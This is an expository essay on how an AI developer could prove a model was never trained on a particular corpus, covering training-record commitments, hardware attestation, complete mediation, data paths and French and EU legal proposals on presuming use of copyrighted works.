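# Proving that an AI model was never trained on a particular corpus

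## What it means to say a model was not trained on something

A language model is a computer program whose behaviour depends on a very large set of numbers, its weights. The organisation that builds the model, the developer, usually starts with random weights and runs a training program that adjusts them over weeks or months as it processes an enormous quantity of text. Novelists whose books circulate on pirate sites, patients whose records have leaked, and governments worried about instructions for growing pathogens may all want a claim of absence, a statement that the developer used nothing from a named corpus to train a given model. This excluded corpus can be a single work, a set of records or all the material on a subject.

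The developer has to convince a verifier, who does not simply take the developer's word. *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) formalizes this relation. A developer whose training dataset breaks the verifier's rules has a motive to declare a different one. A sound procedure accepts true accounts and rejects false ones, both with high probability. Rejecting false accounts is the hard part, and how hard it is depends on exactly what the developer claims.

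### Training as a chain of updates

Training proceeds in steps. At each step the program takes a batch of text, cut into tokens (words or fragments of words), measures how badly the current weights predict each token from the ones before it, and shifts every weight a little in the direction that reduces the error. Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021), in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*, write the simplest version of the rule, stochastic gradient descent, in essentially this form:

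$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta\,\frac{1}{b}\sum_{i=1}^{b}\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}(x_i; w_t)}{\partial w}$$

$w_t$ is the weights at step $t$, $x_1$ to $x_b$ are the examples in the batch, $\mathcal{L}$ is the error, and $\eta$ is a small number that sets the size of the shift. The program averages over the batch, updates the weights and moves to the next batch. It keeps no copy of the text unless someone has configured it to.

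Large models use more elaborate rules that also carry a memory of earlier shifts from step to step, the optimizer state. Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, a proposal for certifying training runs, write the general case as

$$(\theta_{i+1}, s_{i+1}) = f(\theta_i, s_i, d_i)$$

where $\theta$ is the weights, $s$ the optimizer state, $d$ the batch of data and $f$ the update program with all its settings. If this equation really describes what the machines did, then whatever information the final weights hold came in through the starting weights, the starting optimizer state, the batches, or the update program itself. A route of this kind is a data path. The optimizer state is easy to forget, but it holds averages of what earlier batches did to the weights, so a developer who resumes training with an old state has brought some history along.

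Apertus is an open model family from two Swiss universities and the Swiss national supercomputing centre. According to *Apertus* (Hernández-Cano, Hägele and colleagues, 2025), the larger version has 70 billion weights and was trained on 15 trillion tokens in 1.1 million steps, with batches that grew from 8.4 million to 16.8 million tokens. Suppose, in round numbers, that a developer trains a model with 70 billion weights on 15 trillion tokens, in one million steps of 15 million tokens each. The developer says that it never used one particular novel of 130,000 tokens, or roughly 95,000 words.

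The novel would make up about nine parts in a billion of the data. Apertus was trained on sequences of 4,096 tokens. The novel would fill 32 of these, and one batch holds about 3,660, so the whole book could fit in a single training step and take up less than 1% of it. Shuffling the data would scatter the book's sequences over as many as 32 steps, but the mathematics doesn't require shuffling.

### One example, or the whole list

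Call everything that training processed $T$ and the excluded corpus $C$. The two possible claims are then short:

- Presence: there is some $x$ in $T$ that came from $C$.
- Absence: for every $x$ in $T$, $x$ did not come from $C$.

The claim that a model was trained on something in a corpus and the claim that it was trained on nothing in it contradict each other, but they need very different evidence. To prove presence, it is enough to show that a single $x$ from the corpus was in the training data, and it hardly matters how the evidence was obtained. *Extracting books from production language models* (2026) describes how researchers extracted four whole books, nearly word for word, from Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, including *1984* and the first Harry Potter novel, without needing Anthropic's list of training data. A leaked file listing or an engineer's email could also show presence.

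Proving that a model was not trained on a corpus requires a complete list of its training inputs and a check of every item. Sampling helps very little with something as small as a novel. A verifier who draws a million sequences at random from the running example, about four billion tokens, has less than a 1% chance of drawing any of the 32 that contain the novel. The claim that the list is complete is itself a claim of absence, and examining the list can't settle it. If a log covers 999,999 of the million steps, the missing step could still hold the novel more than a hundred times over.

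Choi and colleagues ran into this in their experiments. Their test that needs the least computation looks for signs that the model has recently memorized the data the developer declared, which the verifier holds. It cannot detect text the developer added in secret, because the verifier does not know what to test for. Rerunning stretches of the training can expose additions, but not a modest amount confined to a few stretches. They concede that their method cannot yet detect copyright violations.

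With a named novel, the verifier is a little better off because it can get a copy and test the finished model on that book. But the usual tests can only provide evidence that the model was trained on it. In *Detecting Non-Membership in LLM Training Data via Rank Correlations*, Shetty, Haque and colleagues (2026) stress that failing to find signs of training is not by itself evidence that the data stayed out, and they propose a statistical test for absence. Any such test, including theirs, measures traces in the model's behaviour rather than the training itself, which may or may not have left them.

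### Exposure, influence and output

People who say that a model "was not trained on" a book may mean that training never processed it (exposure), that it did not change what the model does (influence), or that the model cannot reproduce it (output). In practice, one of these claims can be true while another is false. *Trustworthy synthetic visual media* (2026), which deals with evidence about AI-generated images, notes that a sample can be in the dataset without materially influencing the model or ever reappearing in its output.

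Apertus is the clearest case of a model that was trained on text but does not reproduce it. Its developers planted passages from Project Gutenberg, a library of out-of-copyright books, in the training data between 1 and 128 times each. They then prompted the model with the opening of a passage and compared its next 500 tokens with the original. On a scale of overlap where 1 is a perfect match, passages planted 128 times scored 0.188, and passages never planted scored 0.178. The developers intended this result. Their training rule leaves about 2% of the tokens out of the error calculation, so the model is never trained to predict a passage without gaps. Hernández-Cano and colleagues still found 22 strong matches among 10,672 probes, all from canonical works such as the Bible and Shakespeare's plays, which also appear repeatedly in ordinary web text with slightly different line breaks.

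Ordinary training often has a similar result without anyone intending it. In *Extracting memorized pieces of (copyrighted) books from open-weight language models*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2025) tested 14 models on 200 titles from Books3, a torrented collection of nearly 200,000 books used to train several well-known models. Most of the models had not memorized most of the books. Meta's Llama 3.1 70B was the exception for a few famous titles, and could produce almost all of the first Harry Potter novel from its opening words. An obscure novel used once in training is much more likely to resemble the rest of the 200 than Harry Potter. So when a developer shows that its model cannot recite such a novel, a verifier learns little about whether the model was trained on it.

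Influence can also be small by design. Differential privacy is a training method that mathematically limits how much the finished model can depend on any one training example. *VaultGemma* (2025) describes a Google model trained this way from the start, and tests found no memorized training text in it. The limit applies to each example separately, so it is looser for a novel split into 32 sequences. Some rights holders might be content with this protection, but VaultGemma was still exposed to every document in its training data.

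A model can reproduce a short passage it was never trained on, though this is practically impossible for a whole novel. In *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On*, Liu, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2025) trained a model and collected 50-token sequences whose second half it could complete word for word from the first. They then deleted those exact sequences from the data and trained a new model from scratch, which still completed about 40% of them. Some of these had near-duplicates in the data, with the same content but small differences. Others were predictable, such as counting. When a stricter filter also removed approximate matches, the share fell to about 1%. Part of the puzzle is therefore what "came from" means in the definition of absence. If the exact string is gone but a lightly edited copy remains, most people would say that training had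 processed the work.

"Never trained on" is a historical claim that the model had no exposure to the corpus. The other two claims cannot replace it, even when a customer cares more about them. Thudi and colleagues show that training on two datasets with no examples in common can, in principle, produce the same weights. They also built substitute batches that left out the examples in question but gave nearly the same update as the originals. They compare this to a castle built from borrowed Lego bricks. If two friends lent identical bricks, nobody can tell from the finished castle whose brick is in the wall. By this argument, no examination of the weights alone could settle whether a model was trained on a corpus, because the same weights are compatible with both histories.

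Researchers disagree about how far a dishonest developer could exploit this. Suliman, Halimi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a Re-evaluation of Data Forging Attacks in Practice*, measured the small numerical differences that appear when someone honestly recomputes a training step, and found that forged batches produce much larger differences, often by several orders of magnitude. *The Measure of Deception* (2025) argues that batches capable of such a forgery are extremely rare in ordinary data, so a forger would have to use examples unusual enough to stand out. Both papers seem right about the forgeries they consider. But they assume that the verifier has a step-by-step record to recompute, so they seem to accept the original point that the proof has to come from how the developer made the weights.

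### Commitments, attestation and launch measurements

The training record is the log of starting weights, code, settings and every batch that the developer says produced the model. A verifier worries that the developer may rewrite the record later, a problem cryptography handles well, and that the record may never have been true.

A commitment is a short fingerprint that fixes data in advance without revealing it. The developer computes it with a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short string, and nobody can feasibly find a second file with the same string. A tree of hashes can reduce billions of documents to one fingerprint. *Utility-Aware Data Pricing* (2026) sketches a ledger with one fingerprint for the list of training documents, another for the starting weights, and then regular entries that name the documents in each batch and fix the updated weights. A developer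 who publishes these fingerprints before a lawsuit cannot remove the novel from the list during the suit without being detected. But the scheme does not check that the training ran as the ledger describes, so a developer could commit to a false record. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026), a survey, describes a more ambitious arrangement in which the developer also proves mathematically that the committed data produced the committed weights, and answers auditors' questions afterwards. Such proofs are substantially harder for training than for a single use of a finished model.

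Attestation uses hardware to address the second worry. A secure processor holds a signing key that the software on the machine cannot read, and uses it to sign a statement about the software it is running. The core of the statement is the launch measurement, a hash of the code and configuration taken when the program starts. If someone has altered the training program beforehand, the hash will be different. *Attesting LLM Pipelines* (Tan, Singer and Anagnostopoulos, 2026) uses the word "attestation" more loosely, for any signed claim about data, code or settings that is bound to the exact contents of a file.

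Aguirre and Millet (2024), in *Verifiable Training of AI Models*, describe a working demonstration in which a security chip of a type found in most servers records hashes of the firmware, the bootloader and critical system files as the machine starts up, then binds the training inputs to the resulting weights. The demonstration covered only fine-tuning, a short extra round of training on an existing model, so in the running example it would leave the 15 trillion earlier tokens unexamined. A launch measurement also covers only startup, so a program with a correct hash can later read any files its operator supplies, unless the measured code itself logs and limits what it reads.

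### The steps of a full proof

A complete proof about the novel would use induction on the update equation, showing that the initial weights do not depend on the novel and that no training step adds anything from it. Suliman and colleagues likewise require random initial weights for a verified sequence of steps to rule out other data. Initial weights are often not random. In *Apertus 1.5*, for example, Xu, Turki and colleagues (2026) started from the finished Apertus 1.0 weights and trained the 70-billion-parameter model on roughly 2 trillion more tokens. Apertus 1.0 is therefore an ancestor model of version 1.5, and a claim of absence for version 1.5 must cover the training data of both, about 17 trillion tokens in total.

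The developer in the running example therefore has four things to establish, and a gap in any of them is enough to let 130,000 tokens through:

1. Every data path into the weights passed through a check that recorded what came in, which security engineers call complete mediation.
2. The same holds for every ancestor model, whether the developer reused its weights or trained on text that it had written.
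3. The record belongs to these weights. Running the declared batches through the declared code gives this model, and a verifier can test that with a replay check, which recomputes selected steps.
4. A search of the whole record, near-duplicates included, does not turn up the novel, and the verifier knows the search's miss rate, the share of such material that it would fail to catch.

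## Who asks for proof of absence, and who must supply it

Not everyone who wants a claim of absence needs all four steps. A judge, a data protection authority, a biosecurity official and a researcher who sets exams for models ask different questions and may accept different evidence. Evidence for a claim about 15 trillion tokens will often be inconclusive, so it also matters who loses in that case.

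In an ordinary copyright case, the author has to prove that the developer used her novel. One example would be enough, but it is hard to find because the developer holds the training data and often treats it as a trade secret. French senators have proposed reversing this burden in some cases, so that the developer would have to prove that it did not use the book.

### The French presumption of use

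Laure Darcos and five other senators introduced their bill in December 2025, just after government-run talks between AI companies and rights holders ended without a deal. The version the Senate passed, *Proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels* (Sénat, 2026), would add one rule of evidence to the intellectual property code. Unless someone proves otherwise, the court in any civil dispute would presume that the provider of an AI model or system used a protected work as soon as a clue (*indice*) makes that use plausible (*vraisemblable*). The clue can concern the system's development, deployment or output. The rule would also apply to pending cases.

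A single clue is enough to trigger the presumption, according to *Avis sur une proposition de loi relative à l'instauration d'une présomption d'exploitation* (2026), the Conseil d'État's opinion of 19 March 2026 on the bill. The Conseil d'État is France's highest administrative court and also advises parliament on bills. The clue could come from the model's answers, an expert report, a scientific article, a public admission by the company or a document that surfaced in a foreign lawsuit. A Sénat committee briefing, *Présomption d'utilisation des contenus culturels par les fournisseurs d'IA* (2026), adds output in the style of an author and resemblances between a work and the output. Maurel's report for the National Assembly's culture committee, *Rapport fait au nom de la commission des affaires culturelles* (2026), would also count proof that AI companies had used pirate libraries.

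These clues differ greatly in strength. Long verbatim passages come close to proving exposure. A resemblance in style is weak evidence, since a model can pick up a style from reviews, imitations and other writers of the same school. Short verbatim passages fall in between, since a model can complete some that it was never trained on, as Liu and colleagues found. So a developer that never trained on a novel could still trigger the presumption, and would then need a proof of absence.

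For an obscure novelist, whose book the model is unlikely to recite, the most useful clue is probably evidence that the company trained on a pirate library containing the book. Evidence of training on Books3, for example, would make it plausible that the company used every book in that collection.

Once the presumption applies, the developer can rebut it. According to the Conseil d'État, the developer can submit any evidence that its model or system did not use the work, and may ask the court to appoint an expert, who would work under rules that protect trade secrets. The judge then weighs the evidence from both sides. The bill prescribes no particular kind of proof, so in practice the developer has to convince the judge, which requires much less than a proof by induction over a million training steps. A credible log, an expert's search of it and an engineer's testimony might be enough.

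But "use" may cover more than training. The Conseil d'État reads the article as covering development, deployment and output. If a chatbot looks up the novel on the web while answering a question, a court might well call that use, and a flawless training record would then be no defence.

Developers also have a defence that needs no proof of absence. The Conseil d'État stresses that the court would presume use, not infringement. A developer could therefore concede that it used the novel and rely on the European copyright exception for text and data mining, which permits automated copying for analysis. The exception requires lawful access and does not apply if the rights holder has expressly reserved the rights, which is usually called opting out. A claim of absence matters most for pirated copies and works whose owners have opted out, because this defence fails there. The Court of Justice of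 the European Union is now considering whether the exception covers the training of chatbots at all, and Maurel expects that a ruling could come in early 2027.

The company being sued may not have trained the model. A firm that builds an application on someone else's model counts as the provider of a system, and it may have no training records. The Conseil d'État notes that such a firm could bring the model's developer into the case and pass on the liability. It nevertheless suggested that rights holders should be able to invoke the presumption against either company from the start, and the Senate agreed.

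The Senate passed the bill unanimously on 8 April 2026, and the Assembly's culture committee approved it unchanged on 2 June. It has not advanced since. The Assembly ran out of time for it that month, Burnod reported in *Assemblée nationale* (2026) for the trade newsletter Satellifacts. The French AI developer Mistral and the industry association Afnum continued to oppose it, according to Satellifacts' *PPL Darcos / IA et droit d'auteur* (2026). The bill came back on 19 November, a day when the Socialist group set the agenda, with 110 amendments to its single article.

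The day before, the culture committee had voted for a compromise amendment, but Burnod (2026) noted in *Assemblée nationale / PPL Darcos* that this did not guarantee the full Assembly would get to the bill. The Assembly did not get to it, Journal du Net reported on 20 November in *La proposition de loi Darcos n'a pas pu être examinée* (2026), so the presumption is not law. In June, Maurel had argued that the bill could pass before parliament pauses for the 2027 presidential election only if the Assembly adopted the Senate's exact wording. An amended bill would have to go back to the Senate, so the compromise may have left too little time to pass it.

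### Whether the proof is impossible

Opponents object that nobody can give the proof the bill demands. Alexandre Rudoni, a lawyer at Hogan Lovells Cadwalader, writes in Journal du Net's *Présomption d'utilisation* (2026) that a company cannot show that one work is absent from billions of parameters. *Amendement N°AC4* (Bothorel, 2026), which would delete the article, repeats the arguments of the Conseil national des barreaux, the national body of the French bar. It argues that a developer can hardly show that such a large and mixed corpus lacks a given item, and cannot realistically hand over all its training data. It adds that a presumption nobody can rebut in practice would make the right to a defence illusory. The amendment also invokes the presumption of innocence, which seems irrelevant now that the bill covers only civil disputes.

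Supporters reply that only the developer holds the evidence. The Conseil d'État started from this imbalance and concluded that the bill aims to put the two sides on an equal footing and respects the right to a fair trial. The Sénat committee gave little credence to claims of impossibility from companies whose core business is processing data on a massive scale. Maurel compares AI with other industries, where manufacturers are responsible for tracing what goes into their products.

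Both sides seem to me to put the difficulty in the wrong place.

The search would run over the training data, not the model's parameters, and finding one known book in 15 trillion tokens is a large but ordinary computing job. It is harder to show that the data searched is all the data used in training, and a company's skill at processing data doesn't help it prove that. A developer that plans for this question before training can produce far better evidence than one that first faces it in a lawsuit three years later. The objection is therefore strongest for existing models. Because the bill would apply to pending cases, it could require records that a developer never kept.

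Rudoni has a better argument about court experts: the author can already ask for one, so a presumption is unnecessary if the expert can enlighten the judge. But a presumption decides who loses when the expert cannot settle the question. Suppose the expert finds that a tenth of the data logs are gone and that the novel is not in the rest. The author would lose under the ordinary rules for lack of proof, but might win under the bill after starting with a plausible clue.

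Maurel openly hopes that developers who know they may have to prove absence will document their sources, or buy a licence and avoid the question.

### Disclosure in place of a clue

Supporters of the French bill cite the European Parliament as an ally, but the Parliament wants a different trigger for the presumption. In its resolution of 10 March 2026, *Copyright and generative artificial intelligence*, the Parliament asked the European Commission to propose a rebuttable presumption that would apply only where a provider has not fully met its transparency duties. An author would not need any indication that her own book was used. The presumption would cover both training and material that a system looks up while answering. A provider that lost in court would pay the rights holder's reasonable costs.

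The duty would be heavy, since the Parliament wants an itemised list of every protected work used for training. Copyright arises automatically, without registration, so the list would have to include a large share of ordinary web pages and forum posts, making it close to a full inventory of the training data. Anyone could then check whether a particular novel was listed. But nobody could tell from the list alone whether it was complete, so a developer that used the novel and left it off would also escape the presumption, unless someone found out.

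The resolution does not bind the European Commission. In its *Follow-up to the European Parliament non-legislative resolution on copyright*, the Commission does not commit to a presumption and promises only to "explore the need for complementary mechanisms" that would help rights holders get information. It is also finishing a study of a registry in which rights holders could record their opt-outs with digital fingerprints of their works. Such a registry could give developers an excluded corpus in machine-searchable form.

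For now the Commission relies on the public summary of training content that the EU's AI Act already requires for general-purpose models. The developer fills in a template that the Commission published in July 2025. The developer must describe its public and private datasets, list the large public ones, and explain which crawlers it ran, when, and what type of content they collected. For text scraped from the web, it has to name only the top 10% of domains by amount of content collected. Small and medium-sized companies name the top 5% or 1,000 domains, whichever is fewer.

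A partial list of domains cannot support a claim of absence. Suppose the developer in the running example scraped ten million domains. It would name one million and leave out nine million, and a small company could name 1,000 and leave out 9,999,000. The novel could be on any of the unnamed domains, or on a named one, because a domain name does not show which pages the developer took. The European Commission also recommends that developers voluntarily give rights holders more detail about specific domains on request, but a truthful answer that the developer took nothing from the novelist's own site would not rule out copies taken from other sites.

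However, the summary can help to prove presence. If a developer lists a site known for pirated books, an author suing under the French bill would have her clue, and nothing else in the summary would help the developer rebut it.

### When a model counts as anonymous

A patient whose leaked records may be in the training data can turn instead to European data protection law. That law applies to personal data, so a developer can largely take its finished model outside it by showing that the model is anonymous. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national authorities, set out the test for anonymity in its *Opinion 28/2024* of December 2024.

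Under the opinion, a model trained on personal data is not automatically anonymous, and authorities decide case by case. To have a model treated as anonymous, the developer has to show that the likelihood of someone extracting personal data about people in the training set from the model is insignificant, and so is the likelihood of someone obtaining such data by querying it, on purpose or by accident. Both assessments must take into account all the means that anyone is reasonably likely to use. Authorities look at how the developer selected and cleaned its data, how it trained the model, and how well the model resists known attacks, such as attempts to make it recite training text, to reconstruct records, or to work out whether a particular person's data was in the training set. The French authority, the CNIL, published guidance in 2025 on how developers should carry out and document this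 analysis.

Anonymity in this sense mostly concerns what the model outputs, along with what an attacker could extract from its weights. A model can be anonymous even if it was exposed to every record in its training set. A model trained on a million patient files with strong differential privacy, the method behind VaultGemma, might pass the test, while one trained on a single file that it memorized would fail. A finding of anonymity therefore gives the patient protection against disclosure but almost no evidence about whether the file was used in training. The Board treats the lawfulness of the training separately, and an authority can still penalize a developer for unlawful training even if the finished model is anonymous.

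### Hazardous biology and exam questions

Biosecurity officials worry about what a model could help someone do, so they may want its training data to exclude text on how to make pathogens more dangerous. The excluded corpus is then a subject with no fixed list of works, which is harder to search for than a novel. But one stray paper probably matters less to them than one copied novel matters to its author, so they might accept a filter with a low, measured miss rate, together with tests showing that the model lacks the dangerous knowledge.

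Researchers who measure what models can do need to know that a model wasn't trained on their test questions. Otherwise a high score may only reflect memory. They can usually tolerate a small leak because its effect is limited. If 10 questions in a 1,000-question exam leaked, the score could rise by at most one percentage point. Researchers can also write new questions after the developer has fixed the weights. As long as these aren't reworked versions of older questions, the dates alone prove that the model wasn't trained on them. A novelist who wants proof about an already published book doesn't have this option.

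Courts and customers often work with weaker evidence than any of this, such as an inspection of the files or a signed company declaration. The table lists the claim each asker would ideally want and what would probably satisfy them.

| Asker | Exact claim | Standard of proof |
|---|---|---|
| Author suing under the French bill | The provider did not use this work, in training or otherwise | The judge's conviction, once a plausible clue has shifted the burden to the provider |
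| European Parliament, in its proposed rule | The itemised list names every protected work used | Full compliance with the disclosure duty, failing which courts presume use |
| Data protection authority | Nobody can obtain training subjects' personal data from the model | Insignificant likelihood, given all means reasonably likely to be used |
| Biosecurity official | Training included no hazardous text on a subject | A low, measured miss rate, with tests of what the model knows |
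| Researcher who tests models | Training included none of the test questions | A leak too small to change the result, or questions written after training |

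## Why every path into the weights must be watched

A search for the novel is only as reliable as the log being searched. A judge might accept a log that looks complete, but a sceptical verifier will want a reason to believe that it records everything that reached the weights. Computer security engineers faced a very similar problem in the early 1970s, and most of their solution also applies to training.

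### The reference monitor

The US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share the same computers, including people with no clearance who could write and run their own programs. Anderson (1972), in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study*, set out what a panel of experts thought would make this safe. The core of the plan was a reference monitor, which compares every attempt by a program to use data, a device or another program with a list of what the current user may do. The mechanism has to meet three requirements:

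- Nobody can tamper with it.
- It always runs, without exception.
- It is small enough for people to analyse and test completely.

Size matters because otherwise nobody can know that the mechanism works in every case and that no program skips it.

Anderson used these requirements to explain why the Air Force could not certify GCOS III, a Honeywell operating system of the time. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory. But to read a file, a program had to call the operating system, which then worked on the user's behalf with that limit switched off, so the check did not always run. The operating system itself did not qualify as the check either, because it had 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, far too many to examine completely, and several teams had already broken into it.

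Any program that can skip the check becomes part of the security mechanism and has to meet the same requirements. In a training run, this includes any engineer's script that can write to the weights without going through the logger. The verifier has to examine that script as closely as it examines the logger.

Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, used the name "complete mediation" for the rule that the check must always run. They applied it to start-up, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. A months-long training run will crash now and then, and engineers restart it from a checkpoint, which is a saved copy of the weights, perhaps after removing some bad data or changing a setting. A logger that covers only undisturbed training would miss these restarts. Saltzer and Schroeder were also wary of systems that save time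 by relying on an earlier check, because circumstances may have changed since.

They observed that security is a negative requirement, which is hard to prove because one has to show that the designers anticipated every possible threat. Anderson wrote that when a "tiger team" tries to break into a computer and fails, the only conclusion is that the computer's security is unknown. A verifier who probes a finished model for traces of the novel and finds none is in roughly the same position.

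The analogy with training has a weak point, because a reference monitor protects a computer's owner from its users, while in a training run the party being checked owns the computer. Liu and Sharma assume that the developer controls the training script, data pipeline, memory and storage. In the fast version of their system, a deliberately obscured program takes the measurements, and they make the engineering assumption that the developer cannot imitate or alter it. Any other design also needs such an assumption, often about secure hardware.

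The software that trains a large model is also hard to check because, with its libraries, drivers and operating system, it runs to millions of lines of code. The developer therefore needs a gate, a small separate program that is the only one able to pass data to the update program and that logs everything it passes.

The gate should refuse anything the developer has not declared, which Saltzer and Schroeder call a fail-safe default. If the gate uses a list of permitted files and someone forgets to add one, training stops and an engineer soon finds out why. With a list of forbidden files, someone could leave out the novel and training would carry on without anyone noticing. Tan and colleagues propose a gate for models, datasets and software packages that quarantines anything arriving without enough evidence of its origin.

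The developer can't rely on logging every input and refusing none. Saltzer and Schroeder found that systems that record violations instead of preventing them were rare, because a clever attacker can erase the traces. Commitments largely answer this objection for entries already in the log, but they don't cover inputs that were never logged.

### The data paths

Information can enter the update equation through the starting weights and optimizer state, the batches, and the update program. In a real company, these amount to at least nine routes into the weights.

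| Data path | How the novel could get in | What a check must record |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset files | As text in any file the training program reads | Each sequence, at the moment the program reads it |
| Starting weights | Inside an earlier model or an old optimizer state | The seed that generated random weights, or the earlier model's full history |
| Code and configuration | As text in a script, a test file or a prompt template | Exact copies of all code, libraries and settings, and of the tokenizer |
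| Network access during training | As a download in the middle of the run | Every response, or evidence that the network was off |
| Tools and live environments | As a web page that a search tool returns to the model | Everything the model received, and every score |
| Human labels and demonstrations | As a passage that a contractor pastes or retypes | The full text of each contribution, and who made it |
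| Later fine-tuning | In a small dataset after the main run | The same as for the main run, in every later round |
| Direct edits to a checkpoint | As changes to the weights that someone computed elsewhere | Fingerprints of the weights after each step and before the next |
| Undeclared runs | In a run whose weights the developer releases in place of the declared ones | A match between the released weights and the last entry in the record |

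Dataset files look easy, since the developer can hash them before training. But a large dataset does not fit in memory. It stays on disk, and the training program fetches records as it needs them, usually in random order. Someone could swap a file after the developer has hashed it and swap it back after the program has read it. Chantasantitam, Caulfield and colleagues (2026), in *PAL\*M*, therefore hash each record at the moment the program reads it. They combine the hashes by multiplication in a finite field, a number system in which results never grow beyond a fixed size:

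$$H = \prod_b h(b)^{m_b}$$

Here $b$ is a record joined to its position in the dataset, $h$ turns it into a number, and $m_b$ is how many times the program read it. Multiplication gives the same result in any order, so reading the records in random order doesn't change $H$. Swapping two records in the dataset does change $H$, because each record is joined to its position. Reading the novel's 32 sequences would multiply $H$ by 32 extra factors, so it would no longer match the declared dataset.

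Hashing this way slows a program considerably when the program does little else. In one test, a program that only computed statistics about a collection of novels took 577 minutes with hashing and 332 without. Training does far more work on each record, so hashing slows it by a much smaller proportion. Nobody can search $H$ for a novel, because it is only a fingerprint, so the developer also has to keep the text.

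Even random starting weights need checking. Choi and colleagues point out that a developer could declare the finished weights as the starting point, leaving no training to account for. The developer could also start from weights that look random but were chosen to be close to the finished ones, and statistical tests of randomness are too loose to rule this out. Choi and colleagues therefore have the developer commit in advance to the random seed, the number from which a program generates the starting weights.

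According to Tan and colleagues, the public hubs where developers share models mix weights with code, and some file formats can run that code as soon as someone loads the file. Such code could contain text or fetch it. The record should also include the tokenizer, the program that cuts text into tokens, as Chantasantitam and colleagues require, because its list of fragments usually comes from a body of text, though the list can hold very little of a novel.

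A little information about the novel can also reach the final weights if developers use it as a test text when choosing between checkpoints. Picking the best of 1,000 checkpoints passes on at most about 10 bits, far too little for a page of prose, so a novelist can probably ignore this. But it matters to a researcher who sets exams, because choosing the checkpoint with the best exam score inflates that score.

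Reinforcement learning is harder to cover. The model attempts tasks, a grader scores the attempts, and the update program makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the text is written by the model or returned by its tools during the run, so the developer cannot list it beforehand. If the model opens a web page that contains a chapter of the novel, training has processed that chapter. Even when the update program does not train the model to predict the page, it adjusts the weights according to what the model wrote after reading it. A grader that rewards resemblance to the novel could also teach the model the text gradually, without showing it a page. The developer can log all of this as it happens, or limit the tools to a frozen copy of the web that the developer has already searched.

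The gate can store every word that human contributors submit, but it can't record everything they have read. A contractor who loves the novel may write demonstrations in its style or prefer answers that resemble it, and no record will show why. A claim that the model was never trained on the novel is therefore workable only if it covers the novel's text and excludes contractors' memories of it.

To detect edits between steps, Liu and Sharma fingerprint the weights and the optimizer state before and after each update. The state after one step has to match the state before the next, so a change made in between causes a mismatch.

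A gate on the declared run cannot observe an undeclared run, but an undeclared run can affect the declared model only through some other path in the table, for example as starting weights, a checkpoint edit or generated text in a dataset. If the gate covers all of those paths, the developer can still cheat by releasing the undeclared model under the declared model's name. Comparing the released weights with the final weights in the record would expose this.

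### One unwatched step

ADEPT, an early time-sharing system that Saltzer and Schroeder describe, labelled every new file with the highest classification of any data that went into it. A program that read one secret file and a hundred public ones produced a secret file, and anything computed from that file was secret too. A model's weights need a similar label with only two values, "shown to be clean" and "not shown to be clean".

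Let $A_t$ be the statement that nothing from the excluded corpus has entered by the start of step $t$, and let $c_t$ be the statement that nothing from it entered during step $t$ by any path. Then

$$A_{t+1} = A_t \wedge c_t$$

where $\wedge$ means "and". For a run of $n$ steps this gives

$$A_n = A_0 \wedge c_0 \wedge c_1 \wedge \dots \wedge c_{n-1}$$

A full proof needs this induction. $A_0$ covers the starting weights, the optimizer state and the code. The running example has a million steps, so the developer has to establish a million and one statements, $A_0$ and one for each step. If it cannot establish $c_{400,000}$, it cannot establish $A_t$ for any later step, however carefully it watched the remaining 599,999.

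Liu and Sharma use the same inductive structure to prove that an honest record always passes their checks. The verifier in their protocol has the starting weights and optimizer state, so the starting point of the induction does not depend on trusting the developer.

More training on clean data may make the model forget whatever came in during a gap, but it cannot undo the exposure. To repair the gap, the developer can return to a checkpoint from before it and train again from there. If the gap is at step 400,000 of a million-step run, this means repeating about 60% of the run. A gap in the last thousand steps means repeating only 0.1%, so it is better to look for gaps while the run is still going.

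Small failure rates add up over a long run. If a logger has a one-in-a-million chance of missing each step, independently of the others, a run of a million steps has only about a 37% chance of being logged completely. An honest developer could therefore easily be unable to prove a true claim.

The induction requires the verifier to treat every gap as if the whole novel might have come through it. The verifier often knows more about a gap, such as how long it lasted or how much data could have passed, but that supports only the weaker claim that at most a certain amount came in unseen, not that nothing did.

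### What a launch measurement settles

If a secure processor can use a launch measurement to confirm the identity of the training program, the verifier might be able to take a shortcut and trust whatever that program did.

Asad, McClurg and Woodhead (2026), in *AMD SEV-SNP*, explain how the measurement works on one widely used family of server chips. The secure processor builds a protected virtual machine, a simulated computer with encrypted memory, by loading one page of memory at a time. After each page it updates a running hash:

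$$D_{k+1} = \mathrm{SHA384}(D_k,\ \mathrm{SHA384}(\text{page}_k),\ \text{address},\ \text{type},\ \text{permissions})$$

SHA384 is a standard hash function. Each value depends on the one before, so changing a single byte in an ordinary page, or loading the same pages in a different order, changes the final hash.

In a typical launch, the hash covers the firmware, the core of the operating system, its start-up files and settings, and the processor's initial state. It does not cover disks connected later, downloaded code, or anything that changes while the machine runs. Developers can extend the chain by having each layer of software measure the next before handing over control. *Double Blind Evals* (2026) describes a design for confidential safety tests in which this chain reaches the application. A developer could measure the training program in the same way, but the 15 trillion tokens of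 training data would still arrive after launch, so the launch hash would not cover them.

A matching hash also identifies a program without showing what the program does. A training program that runs any script it finds on a disk would have the correct hash whatever the scripts did. The verifier therefore needs to read the source code and confirm that it produces the measured program, normally by rebuilding the program and comparing hashes. In practice this usually fails. Wilde, Gutfleisch and colleagues (2026), in *They don't care about this*, examined 115 deployments of software for secure processors and could reproduce the measurement of only ten, three of which required information that was not public. Most of the failures were among the 88 projects that did not publish both the source code and a reference to compare it with. The deployments were mostly open-source tools and cloud products,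 not training systems, but a developer that starts using secure processors for training would probably have the same problem.

A launch measurement identifies the program that read the data, and that program has to be the gate. The gate also has to get its record to the verifier. The AMD design allows this by letting a running program put 64 bytes of its choice into the signed statement, enough for a hash of a log of any length. Chantasantitam and colleagues do something similar on Intel's version of the technology, binding hashes of the dataset, the settings and the resulting model to the measured program. A verifier who has read the code and trusts the hardware can then conclude that this program produced the log.

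### Lessons from software builds

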